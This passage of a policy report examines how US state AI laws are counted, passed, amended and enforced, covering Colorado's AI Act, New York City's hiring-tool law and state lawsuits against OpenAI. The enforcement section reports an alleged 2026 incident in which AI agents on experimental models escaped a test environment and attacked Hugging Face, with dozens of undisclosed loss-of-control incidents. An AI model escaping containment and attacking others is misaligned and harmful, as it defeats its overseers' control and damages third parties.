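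MultiState gives no agreement figure for its 26 laws, and the estimates by Adler and Ball are individual judgments. Some projects check their coding without measuring agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses an AI model to help extract information from policy documents, and two people check any entry flagged as low-confidence. This should catch doubtful cases but could miss errors in entries that weren't flagged.

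AGORA's codes also blur some distinctions that matter for constraint. The code for evaluation covers "requiring, encouraging, etc." the testing of AI systems, so binding duties and suggestions get the same code. The codebook's example directs the US Secretary of Defense to set performance measures. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the dataset, the status "Enacted" covers documents already in effect and those that will take effect later, so Colorado's original AI Act would have qualified. The archive leaves out general laws, such as civil rights statutes, and includes state laws only as staff come across them, so it can't be used to count state mandates. A researcher could still use the codes and status fields to find enacted documents that apply to private bodies and carry fines, then read those closely.

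The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to classify about 1,000 AGORA documents. Its *AI Governance Map* warns that most of these documents are proposals from the US government, so the results reflect that collection's priorities. The scores measure how extensively a document discusses a subject. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that good coverage of a sector or risk requires clear references and at least several sentences. A one-sentence ban would therefore score lower than a page of recommendations.

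Computational analysis can cover more bills than people can read. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, analysed 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. It used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often appear together and treats each document as a mixture of those groups. The software produced 12 topics, which the researchers combined by hand into seven clusters. A bill could belong to more than one cluster.

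The largest cluster, with 542 bills, concerned synthetic content and generative AI. The next largest concerned task forces and had 531 bills, about 30% of those classified. The cluster on consumer protection and system regulation, which was the closest to regulation of AI companies, had 319. These proportions support Adler and Ball's view that many AI bills only call for studies of AI. However, topic modelling groups bills by vocabulary, so it may confuse a bill that orders audits with one that orders a study of audits, because the two share many words.

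Pham and colleagues' search for copied text may be more useful in the debate over preemption. They compared the bills, sentence by sentence, with three model bills, which are templates that outside groups offer to legislators. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one reportedly from the software company Workday, and one from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences from a template closely matched its text. Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee template, nine to Workday's and four to the council's. These counts are low, but three templates cover only some of the copying. Ball estimates that Colorado's 2024 act was a template for bills in nearly 20 states. The same technique could show how much enacted laws differ, which matters more to the patchwork argument than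 how many there are.

### The Commerce Department's list

Trump's December 2025 order called for an official classification, a Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws due by 11 March 2026. The administration would have had to specify which laws it objected to. The list would have identified conflicts with federal policy rather than measured burden neutrally, but critics could have tested its entries.

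The department missed the deadline. By 24 April it had neither completed nor announced the list, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). It had also repeatedly set and missed deadlines for explaining how states could use the broadband money tied to the list, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026), published on 29 September. These delays suggest the list was still unpublished then, but don't prove it.

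The order names only one state law, Colorado's original AI Act. Baker Botts, a law firm, guessed that the list might also include SB 53, the RAISE Act and California's law on disclosing training data. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration again singled out Colorado's act when it proposed further action against state AI laws in July 2026. Colorado had repealed the act two months earlier.

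The missing list leaves a gap in the administration's case, but it is weak evidence that state laws are harmless. Officials may have delayed the list because they were short of staff, wary of lawsuits or hoping that Congress would act first.

### Many narrow laws

Startups and technology companies have a reasonable objection to classifying bills this way. Even if each law is narrow, a company that operates nationally has to follow every one that applies to it. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, argues that the main problem is inconsistency rather than any single rule, and that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Jones makes the same argument for larger technology companies, pointing to differences in definitions, duties and enforcement, but neither source estimates the cost.

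In a rough test using MultiState's summaries, the argument looks weak for health insurers. Maryland and Nebraska bar them from denying care solely on the basis of an AI system's output, and Texas bars automated systems from making such denials. An insurer that has a qualified person decide every denial would meet the main requirement of all three laws. Maryland also requires audits and performance reviews, which add some work, but the three laws mostly require the same thing.

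The argument is much stronger for companies that run chatbots. Nine of the 26 laws, from eight states, could apply to a company that offers a companion or wellness chatbot nationwide. Some of their duties overlap. California requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI when users might be misled, to have a protocol for suicidal users, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. A company that followed those rules everywhere would probably meet most of the requirements in New York and Maine.

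The Illinois and Utah laws are harder to reconcile. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to AI and follow limits on advertising and data sharing. Illinois bars AI from providing therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company could withdraw its therapy chatbot from Illinois or redesign it for the whole country, but it could not sell the same chatbot in both states. These laws come close to the kind of actual contradiction that Adler asked critics of state laws to identify instead of citing the number of bills.

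Babwah Brennen counts 14 companion-chatbot laws from the first half of 2026, which suggests that chatbot companies now face far more state rules than they did in 2025. Engine notes that Oregon lets individuals sue under its new chatbot law, while many other AI laws rely on a state attorney general to enforce them, so two states could require the same disclosure but expose a company to very different legal risks.

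Frontier developers also run chatbots, so these laws apply to them as well as to startups. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and of separate settings for each state over many more customers. Most of the duties concern what a chatbot tells users and how it handles sensitive conversations. These duties don't restrict how a company trains a new model or when it releases one.

State laws aimed at frontier models have been growing more alike. New York amended the RAISE Act to align it with SB 53, and Engine says the two states now share a template. Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law that adds outside audits from 2028. Engine worries that startups building on frontier models will still be affected, which may be true, but this is an objection to the rules themselves rather than to inconsistency between them. The audit requirement does differ between states, but a developer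 that arranged one audit to meet the Illinois standard would face the conflict that Frazier and Thierer predicted only if another state required a different kind.

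## Legislative records: how few bills pass and what happens after signature

Most AI bills never become law, and some that do become law never apply to anyone. Legislatures publish a dated history of each bill, so failed bills are fairly easy to count. Laws that lose their force after signature are harder to follow, because the change usually comes from another bill, a court or an agency, and trackers often miss it.

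### Passage rates from a single tracker

State legislators introduced 635 AI-related bills in 2024 and enacted 99 of them, or 15.6%, according to MultiState. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 144, or 11.9%. Introductions rose by 90% and enactments by 45%, so citing only introductions makes growth look twice as fast as it does when counting enactments.

Fewer than 15% of state bills become law on average, according to MultiState. Because that figure is only an upper limit, it can't show exactly how AI bills compare. If the true average is 14%, AI bills passed at a slightly higher rate than others in 2024 and a slightly lower rate in 2025. If it is 11%, they passed at a higher rate in both years. These numbers give little reason to think that legislators reject AI bills unusually often.

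States seem to reject the more demanding AI bills. MultiState found about a dozen bills in 2025 that would have put broad duties on deployers, and none of the bills modelled on Colorado's AI Act became law. Virginia's came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Connecticut's passed the state senate but never got a house vote, according to IAPP.

Colorado's record shows a similar pattern. CAID's *State Spotlight*, a report by the University of Denver team, counts 38 bills mainly about AI since 2021. Thirteen of them, about a third, became law, even though nine of the 38 were new in 2026. Three bills against deepfakes passed, while three attempts to regulate pricing algorithms failed, one of them by veto. The Denver team found that successful bills tended to address well-defined harms with identifiable victims, and that failed bills tended to be broader, more legally novel or more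 threatening to organised business. If other states are similar, an overall passage rate overstates the chances of a bill that would constrain AI companies.

The 9% passage rate on the Future of Privacy Forum's narrower list points the same way, though that count stopped earlier than MultiState's.

### Two-year sessions and companion bills

These percentages divide the number of laws enacted in a year by the number of bills introduced that year. That works poorly for two-year sessions, because a bill introduced in 2025, carried over and signed in 2026 counts as an introduction in 2025 but as a law in 2026. This tends to lower the rate in odd years and raise it in even ones, so part of the fall from 15.6% to 11.9% may be due to the timing of sessions. Tracking each session's bills until the session ends would avoid the problem.

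Laws from New Jersey and Virginia are also harder to count by year because those states' last session ran from 2024 to 2025. MultiState's list of laws enacted in 2025 includes two Virginia bills that became law in 2024, because MultiState considers them part of the 2025 session.

Companion bills also lower the apparent passage rate. In its analysis of the 2025 laws, MultiState counted each pair of New York companion bills as one law but as two introductions. The RAISE Act passed, but this method counts it as two bills introduced and one enacted, a 50% success rate.

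Counting each pair of companion bills as one proposal would raise the passage rate. If a share *c* of *N* bills comes in pairs, the list contains *N*(1 − *c*/2) separate proposals. MultiState's 2025 passage rate would be 13.2% if a fifth of the bills had a companion and 14.9% if two fifths did. MultiState doesn't publish the real share, but even if every bill had a companion, more than three quarters of the proposals would have failed.

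A comparable rate for 2026 can't be calculated until the remaining sessions end. In June, Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reported more than 1,500 AI bills under consideration. NYU's Center on Technology Policy had counted 109 AI laws by 1 July. These figures give a rate of about 7%, but they use different definitions, and the bills under consideration probably include some left over from 2025. The year was also only half over, and California had not yet enacted an AI law in 2026. By mid-September, Newsom had signed several on chatbots and independent audits, and more were awaiting a decision, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

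### Fewer states, nearly as many laws

The AI laws in NYU's mid-2026 count came from 29 states, down from 39 a year earlier, but the states that passed any averaged about 3.8 each, up from 3.1.

Babwah Brennen thinks Trump's December 2025 order, which threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money, may have contributed to the drop in the number of states passing AI laws. But he found no simple pattern to support this. If the money mattered most, the states with the most to lose should have been the least likely to pass laws. States without new AI laws stood to receive more broadband money on average, but moving California alone into the other group would reverse the comparison. Party control also explains little. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

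The drop is partly due to the timing of legislative sessions. Four states had no regular session in 2026, and ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session on 1 July.

Federal pressure may have affected what states regulated more than how many laws they passed. The order listed child safety and data centres among the subjects federal law should leave to the states, and legislators were active on both. Babwah Brennen cautions that these subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway. But if legislators did drop rules for AI developers in favour of child safety, the number of AI laws could stay the same while developers faced less constraint.

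### Colorado's AI Act after signature

Senators introduced Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, on 10 April 2024, and Governor Polis signed it on 17 May. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess each system's impact, review the system every year and offer people an appeal against harmful decisions. These duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026, according to the official record of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

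Polis had expressed hesitancy about the bill when he signed it. In the spring of 2025, senators including its original sponsor proposed softer requirements and later deadlines, but the session ended before a vote, according to IAPP. During a special session, legislators passed SB 25B-004 on 26 August, and Polis signed it two days later. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's nonpartisan analysis of the final text, *SB 25B-004* (2025), describes a single change, moving the start of the 2024 act's duties to 30 June 2026.

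On 17 March 2026, a working group that Polis had convened in October 2025 released a plan to replace the act. Six weeks later, the federal court order in xAI's case blocked the state from enforcing the act. On 1 May senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189. It passed the senate by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The house had approved the original act by 41 to 22.

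| Bill | Signed | Official effective date | Start of its duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205 | 17 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026; replaced first |
| SB 25B-004 | 28 August 2025 | 25 November 2025 | No new duties |
| SB 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The table shows one postponement of the original act. Crowell & Moring's count of two presumably includes the replacement's later start date. A tracker that relied on official effective dates would wrongly show the 2024 act as in force from the day Polis signed it.

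The replacement removes the annual impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers will still have to give deployers documents on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers will have to tell people when they use such a system, explain its role within 30 days of a harmful decision, and offer a human review. The official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists these duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. But until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

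The new act clearly requires less, but lawyers and researchers disagree about how much it covers. Goodwin says it covers a wider range of technologies and sets a lower threshold for how much a system must influence a decision. CAID, writing about the March draft, thought the new threshold was harder to meet than the old one. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the act's start date.

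The original act changed some behaviour before its repeal. Colorado's Office of Information Technology began to catalogue the state's AI systems, assess their risks and prepare to comply. The state's Judicial Department concluded that the act would cover software that assigns risk scores to people on probation. It asked for seven full-time positions to handle the work and received funding for half of one, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff. Both are government bodies rather than AI developers, and there is less evidence of this kind for companies. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025) describes businesses that use AI in employment decisions as in "compliance limbo", which suggests uncertainty more than a change in conduct. Still, a law can impose costs before it applies, and a record of duties in force would miss them.

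### How trackers recorded Colorado's changes

The 2025 bill that delayed the 2024 act caused the most confusion, partly because of its title, "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems". CAID counts it as a newly signed AI law and says it required disclosure and impact assessments. Elsewhere, the same report correctly describes it as a delay of the 2024 act.

BillTrack50's summary of the delay bill describes a presumption that companies comply if they follow certain guidelines, but the 2024 act already contained such a presumption. Bills that amend a statute often reprint the sections they change, so a person or program summarising the text could easily mistake old duties for new ones.

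The international tracker Digital Policy Alert logged the Colorado senate's vote on the delay in two entries. *Act concerning measures to increase transparency for Artificial Intelligence systems* files the vote under consumer protection and mentions the delay. The other entry files it under data governance, as data protection regulation. Separate entries help users who follow only one policy area, but anyone who added them up would count two regulatory events from a single vote on a bill that gave companies five more months to comply.

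Some trackers have no obvious place to record what happens after signature. LegiScan's *CO SB205* (2024) marks the act as "Passed" with "100% progression" once the governor has signed it. The status columns in IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* run from "Introduced" to "Signed". In May 2026, the day before Polis signed the replacement, Tech Policy Press' *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* still listed the act as "Enacted", with a last update of 17 May 2024. That status was accurate but didn't show when the duties would start.

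Two months after the repeal, a small compliance website called AI Law Tracker also listed SB 24-205 as "Enacted". It gave the date as 1 January 2027, which is the replacement act's date. The site reported that it had rechecked 1,287 of its 1,288 laws that day. Its editors may have treated the two acts as one law, since SB 26-189 formally repealed and reenacted the same part of Colorado's statutes. A company reading the entry could still prepare for duties that no longer exist.

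### Other ways a measure loses force

Legislators can weaken a bill before they pass it. The final version of HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, dropped many of the bill's duties on private companies and applied them only to public bodies, according to MultiState. The law still bans unlawful discrimination, but unequal outcomes alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate.

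Companies in Texas also have 60 days to correct a violation. A company that finds a violation through its own review can avoid prosecution if its risk management programme substantially follows a recognised framework, such as one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. IAPP acknowledges that its tracker treats voluntary steps like this the same as mandatory ones. HB 149 kept its number throughout, so a list of bill numbers and outcomes shows that one AI bill passed but not that it was cut along the way.

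A law's title can also suggest more regulation than its text contains. The Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, a state law signed in 2026, requires a study of chatbot regulation but imposes no rules directly, according to Engine.

Courts can strike down a law after it passes, as they did with California laws on deepfakes. Dean Ball noted in Hyperdimensional that a court struck down one deepfake law under Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, rather than under the First Amendment. He expects other badly drafted deepfake laws to fail in court too. MultiState classed 67 of the 144 laws enacted in 2025 as restrictions on deepfakes, so a series of such rulings could remove a large part of the total. The rulings would change much less for frontier developers, because many of these laws punish the people who make or share the images.

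Agencies can withdraw their own rules without any vote, which is how the AI Diffusion rule on chip exports ended in May 2025.

Other laws expire automatically. According to MultiState, Utah's AI Policy Act will lapse on 1 July 2027 unless legislators extend it again, as they did in 2025. If it lapses, trackers will have no new bill or signature to record.

The EU has postponed some duties under its AI Act, although those on general-purpose models already apply. Most of the act's provisions had been due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported at the end of April that negotiators had reached political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, which changes and simplifies parts of the act and moves some of those duties to later dates. A single status label can't describe such a law well. In mid-July AI Law Tracker marked the whole act "In Effect" while giving 2 August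 as the date for its main obligations.

### Which totals subtract

A yearly count of new laws doesn't need to subtract repealed ones. MultiState's figure of 144 counts the laws legislators passed in 2025, and a repeal in 2026 wouldn't change it. A running total should subtract repealed laws, because readers are likely to take it as the amount of law that now applies.

Few publishers of running totals deduct measures that were later repealed or abandoned. Stanford HAI dropped repealed statutes from its 2025 count of national laws but kept the AI Diffusion rule in its count of federal regulations. MultiState reports 271 major state actions on AI over several years, including laws, regulations and executive orders, and mentions no deductions. CAID describes Colorado's 13 AI laws as "signed into effect", although they include the 2024 act, which had not taken effect at the time and never did.

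Orrick's monthly list groups new laws with "substantially updated" ones. In April 2026, it included New York's amendments to the RAISE Act, which changed an existing law rather than adding a second frontier AI statute. The firm's database lets users filter more than 200 state AI laws by effective date. This helps separate future duties from current ones, provided the date is when the duties begin and not just when the statute takes effect.

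To estimate the duties that apply today, a researcher would start with enacted laws, then remove those whose duties have not begun, those that legislators have repealed or allowed to expire, and those that a court has blocked. Polis signed all three of Colorado's bills between May 2024 and May 2026, but at the start of December 2026 none of their main duties on AI companies had begun.

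## Enforcement records and compliance audits

Once a law's duties begin, someone still has to enforce them. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a census of AI-law enforcement, so there is no reliable figure for how many AI laws go unenforced.

The closest substitute is a tracker kept by the law firm Troutman, whose *Privacy, Security + AI Enforcement Report* (2026) counts 307 enforcement activities on privacy, data security and AI by state attorneys general and specialised privacy regulators from 2020 to April 2026. Forty-three of them date from the first four months of 2026. If that pace holds, the year's total will be about 130, compared with 31 in 2022. The firm lists 12 AI actions for the same four months.

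Troutman defines enforcement broadly, so its count of 307 includes investigations, published guidance and announcements of priorities as well as lawsuits, settlements and consent orders. An attorney general's warning about chatbots may add as much to the total as a settlement. The headline figures also don't separate actions under AI statutes from actions under older laws. The full version, Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026), lists the actions in an appendix, so a researcher could sort them by legal basis.

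Even a complete list of cases would not give an enforcement rate. Some AI laws contain no mandate, so calling them unenforced would be wrong, and others impose duties that haven't taken effect. For the rest, a researcher would need to estimate the number of violations, which is much harder than listing lawsuits.

A list of cases brought by attorneys general would also omit those brought by city agencies and private plaintiffs. Washington, like Oregon, lets consumers harmed by a companion chatbot sue for actual damages, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

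### New York City's hiring law

The best-documented case is Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The city enacted it in late 2021, postponed it twice and began enforcement on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the notice must come 10 business days before the employer uses the tool. The department enforces the law and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

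The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. The main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a longstanding rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

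The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and have different duties. The law would apply to an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decision and no other factor more than 30%, but not to one that gives the score 30% and an interview 40%. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

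### A search by 155 students

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents as a job seeker might, in October and November 2023. They were given a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes per company searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the results, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

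Eighteen of the 391 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. Only 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, the search found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

These numbers look like mass disobedience, but they don't prove it. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

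- The employer doesn't use an automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but is keeping the results private to limit its legal risk.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer in the first group is obeying the law, and one in the fifth is breaking it, but their websites look the same. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can't count the employers that don't comply because they don't know how many the law covers. If it covered only 20 of the 391 employers, 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance with the publication duty. If it covered 200, they would mean 9%.

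The replies to the emails were inconclusive. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The last said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. Its reply is the clearest evidence in the study that the law changed anyone's conduct. But a company that gives up its tool has no audit to post, so it looks the same in a search of websites as one that ignored the law.

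The evidence that some employers withhold bad results is stronger. In the audits that students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several also said that clients had paid for audits of tools that the law covered and then declined to publish the audits. This is second-hand testimony about unnamed companies, but it describes actual violations, which the website search could not identify.

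An employer may have good financial reasons to stay silent. The maximum fine for one violation that lasts a year is $547,500, although the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. If an employer puts the city's chance of catching that violation at 1%, its expected fine is less than $5,500. But publishing a poor impact ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

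In a longer search that took hundreds of hours, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. These included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The researchers contrast this with an industry finding that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but the comparison probably overstates the gap, because such software can track applicants without scoring them. The city had no public repository of audits, and some employers erased earlier audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

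### The comptroller's audit

New York's state comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, could examine the department's own records. The comptroller's December 2025 report covers the first two years of enforcement, July 2023 to June 2025. It called the department's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

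The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in those two years, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The test involved only 12 calls, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

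Misrouted calls alone can't explain why the department recorded only two complaints. If it also lost three quarters of real complaints, people would have tried to complain only about eight times in a city with millions of workers. A more likely explanation is that rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the ranking.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Even if the comptroller's auditors were wrong about half of them, the department missed most of the problems.

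According to Timko and Schmidt, the department took the 32 companies from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union publications that identified employers with published audits, so the sample included only companies that had made at least some visible effort to comply. The comptroller's result is therefore weak evidence about the much larger number of employers that published nothing, and it can't be used as a citywide violation rate.

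The department's head at the time had already told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga described its approach as "education-first". The comptroller's auditors found that the department had also made little use of the help available, and had not consulted the city's technology office about potential violations or followed its own enforcement workbook.

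The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had seldom looked for violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had listed.

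Researchers and auditors disagree about how much of this results from the law itself. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations proactively but rarely did. If the comptroller is right, a more determined agency could enforce the current law much better, at least against employers that have published an audit or admit that the law covers them.

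WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department enforcing Local Law 144 in New York City has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and Levine has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. By early December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began, no public fine against a named employer under the law had come to light.

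Local Law 144 regulates employers, most of which lease their tools, and puts no duty on the companies that build them. A frontier AI law with a compute threshold could have a similar problem with scope, because developers know how much compute they used to train a model, while outsiders often have to estimate it. But only a handful of companies train models that large, so a regulator could question all of them, which New York could never do with its employers.

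### Cases under older laws

Authorities have been much more active against AI companies under laws not written for AI than under AI-specific laws. State attorneys general lead AI enforcement in the United States and rely on existing consumer-protection, civil rights and privacy statutes, according to the law firm Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026). The table lists prominent public actions against frontier developers from June to November 2026, though there may be others. It draws on Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

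| Date, 2026 | Authority | Action | What the authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | Lawsuit against OpenAI over harm to children | By September, a ban on developing new models |
| August | 15 states, led by Iowa | Inquiry into OpenAI's part in a cyberattack | Information about the incident |
| 14 October | Eight states | Separate lawsuits against OpenAI, mainly under consumer-protection law | Penalties, deletion of data, and orders that could halt advanced testing |
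| 14 October | FTC | Reported demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy |
| 16 November | California | Lawsuit against OpenAI under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law | Penalties, repayment, and orders to end the alleged practices |

The California suit concerns how OpenAI, a frontier developer, tests its models. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that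 about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. It also says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The state cites two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and the public-nuisance statute covers interference with rights a community shares.

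The eight October suits are broader. Zweifel-Keegan uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the main claims. Arizona accuses OpenAI of making false statements about safety, hiding design features that foster dependence, releasing an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and offering unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and concealed the resulting hacking incidents. Montana added claims under its general privacy law, and Arkansas used a statute on children's online privacy.

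Some of these claims address conduct that legislators have tried to regulate through new AI laws. Arizona's complaint about professional advice, for example, resembles the Illinois law on AI therapy but rests on a general ban on unfair practices. A tracker would record the Illinois law but not the Arizona complaint.

State enforcement also doesn't follow the party lines of the fight over preemption. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, as are all 15 behind the August inquiry, even though a Republican White House had spent much of the previous year arguing against state regulation of AI.

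The orders the states want could constrain frontier developers more than most AI statutes do, if a court granted them. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, whereas an injunction that stopped advanced testing until a company installed specific safeguards would directly change how that company develops models. But the states have only requested these orders, and their allegations are unproven. A lawsuit takes money and attention from the day it is filed, but only a court order or a settlement can force a company to change its practices.

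It is also hard to tell how much these cases have changed OpenAI's behaviour so far. OpenAI reported on 26 August that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. California served its subpoena on 30 September, too late to have prompted those changes. The 15-state inquiry also began in August, so it may have contributed, but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop its agents from attacking other companies.

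The size of any penalty is just as uncertain. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

General laws also have gaps. A deception claim requires a mismatch between what a company said and what it did, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Claims of unfairness or public nuisance don't depend on promises, but courts have had few chances to apply them to AI model testing. Most of these cases also followed an incident or a reported harm, whereas an AI statute can impose a duty before anything goes wrong.

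### Good compliance, private warnings or young laws

AI statutes may have produced few cases because companies are obeying them, authorities are correcting problems in private, or the laws are too new. Each explanation is plausible for some laws, and each would leave different evidence.

Good compliance is the hardest to confirm from public records, because there could be almost any number of violations without complaints. Random inspections would be much more informative. If New York's inspectors examined 100 randomly chosen employers that use covered tools and found no violations, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such employers were breaking the law. They would need to see the software and ask how managers use its scores, since they would have the same problem as the students if they only searched websites. For Local Law 144, the 17 potential violations among companies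 that had published audits are evidence against good compliance.

Authorities do warn companies privately. WilmerHale notes that New York's department may first contact a company with a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice. Some statutes require a private first step, such as the 60-day correction periods in Texas and in Colorado's replacement act. If every company fixed its problems in that time, the law would work well and produce no public cases. Authorities could show that this happens by publishing how many notices they send and what companies change in response. In New York, the comptroller's findings make private warnings an unlikely explanation for the lack of public cases in the first two years, because the department identified so few problems to warn anyone about and did not check whether companies had fixed them.

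For most other AI statutes, a better explanation is that the laws are new. New York State's law on personalised pricing took effect on 10 November 2025, and California's law on disclosing training data on 1 January 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) lists compliance dates for California's AI laws that run until 2028. Investigations take time, and attorneys general are still building the staff for them. California's attorney general announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", and New York's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026).

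To test whether AI laws have few cases because they are new, a researcher could record how long each law was in force before its first public case and compare it with privacy laws of the same age. If AI laws still had far fewer cases after three or four years, their newness would no longer be a good explanation. The speed of the OpenAI suits suggests that staffing is not the only limit on enforcement. California sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, using laws its lawyers already knew well.

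## Scored rankings of countries and companies

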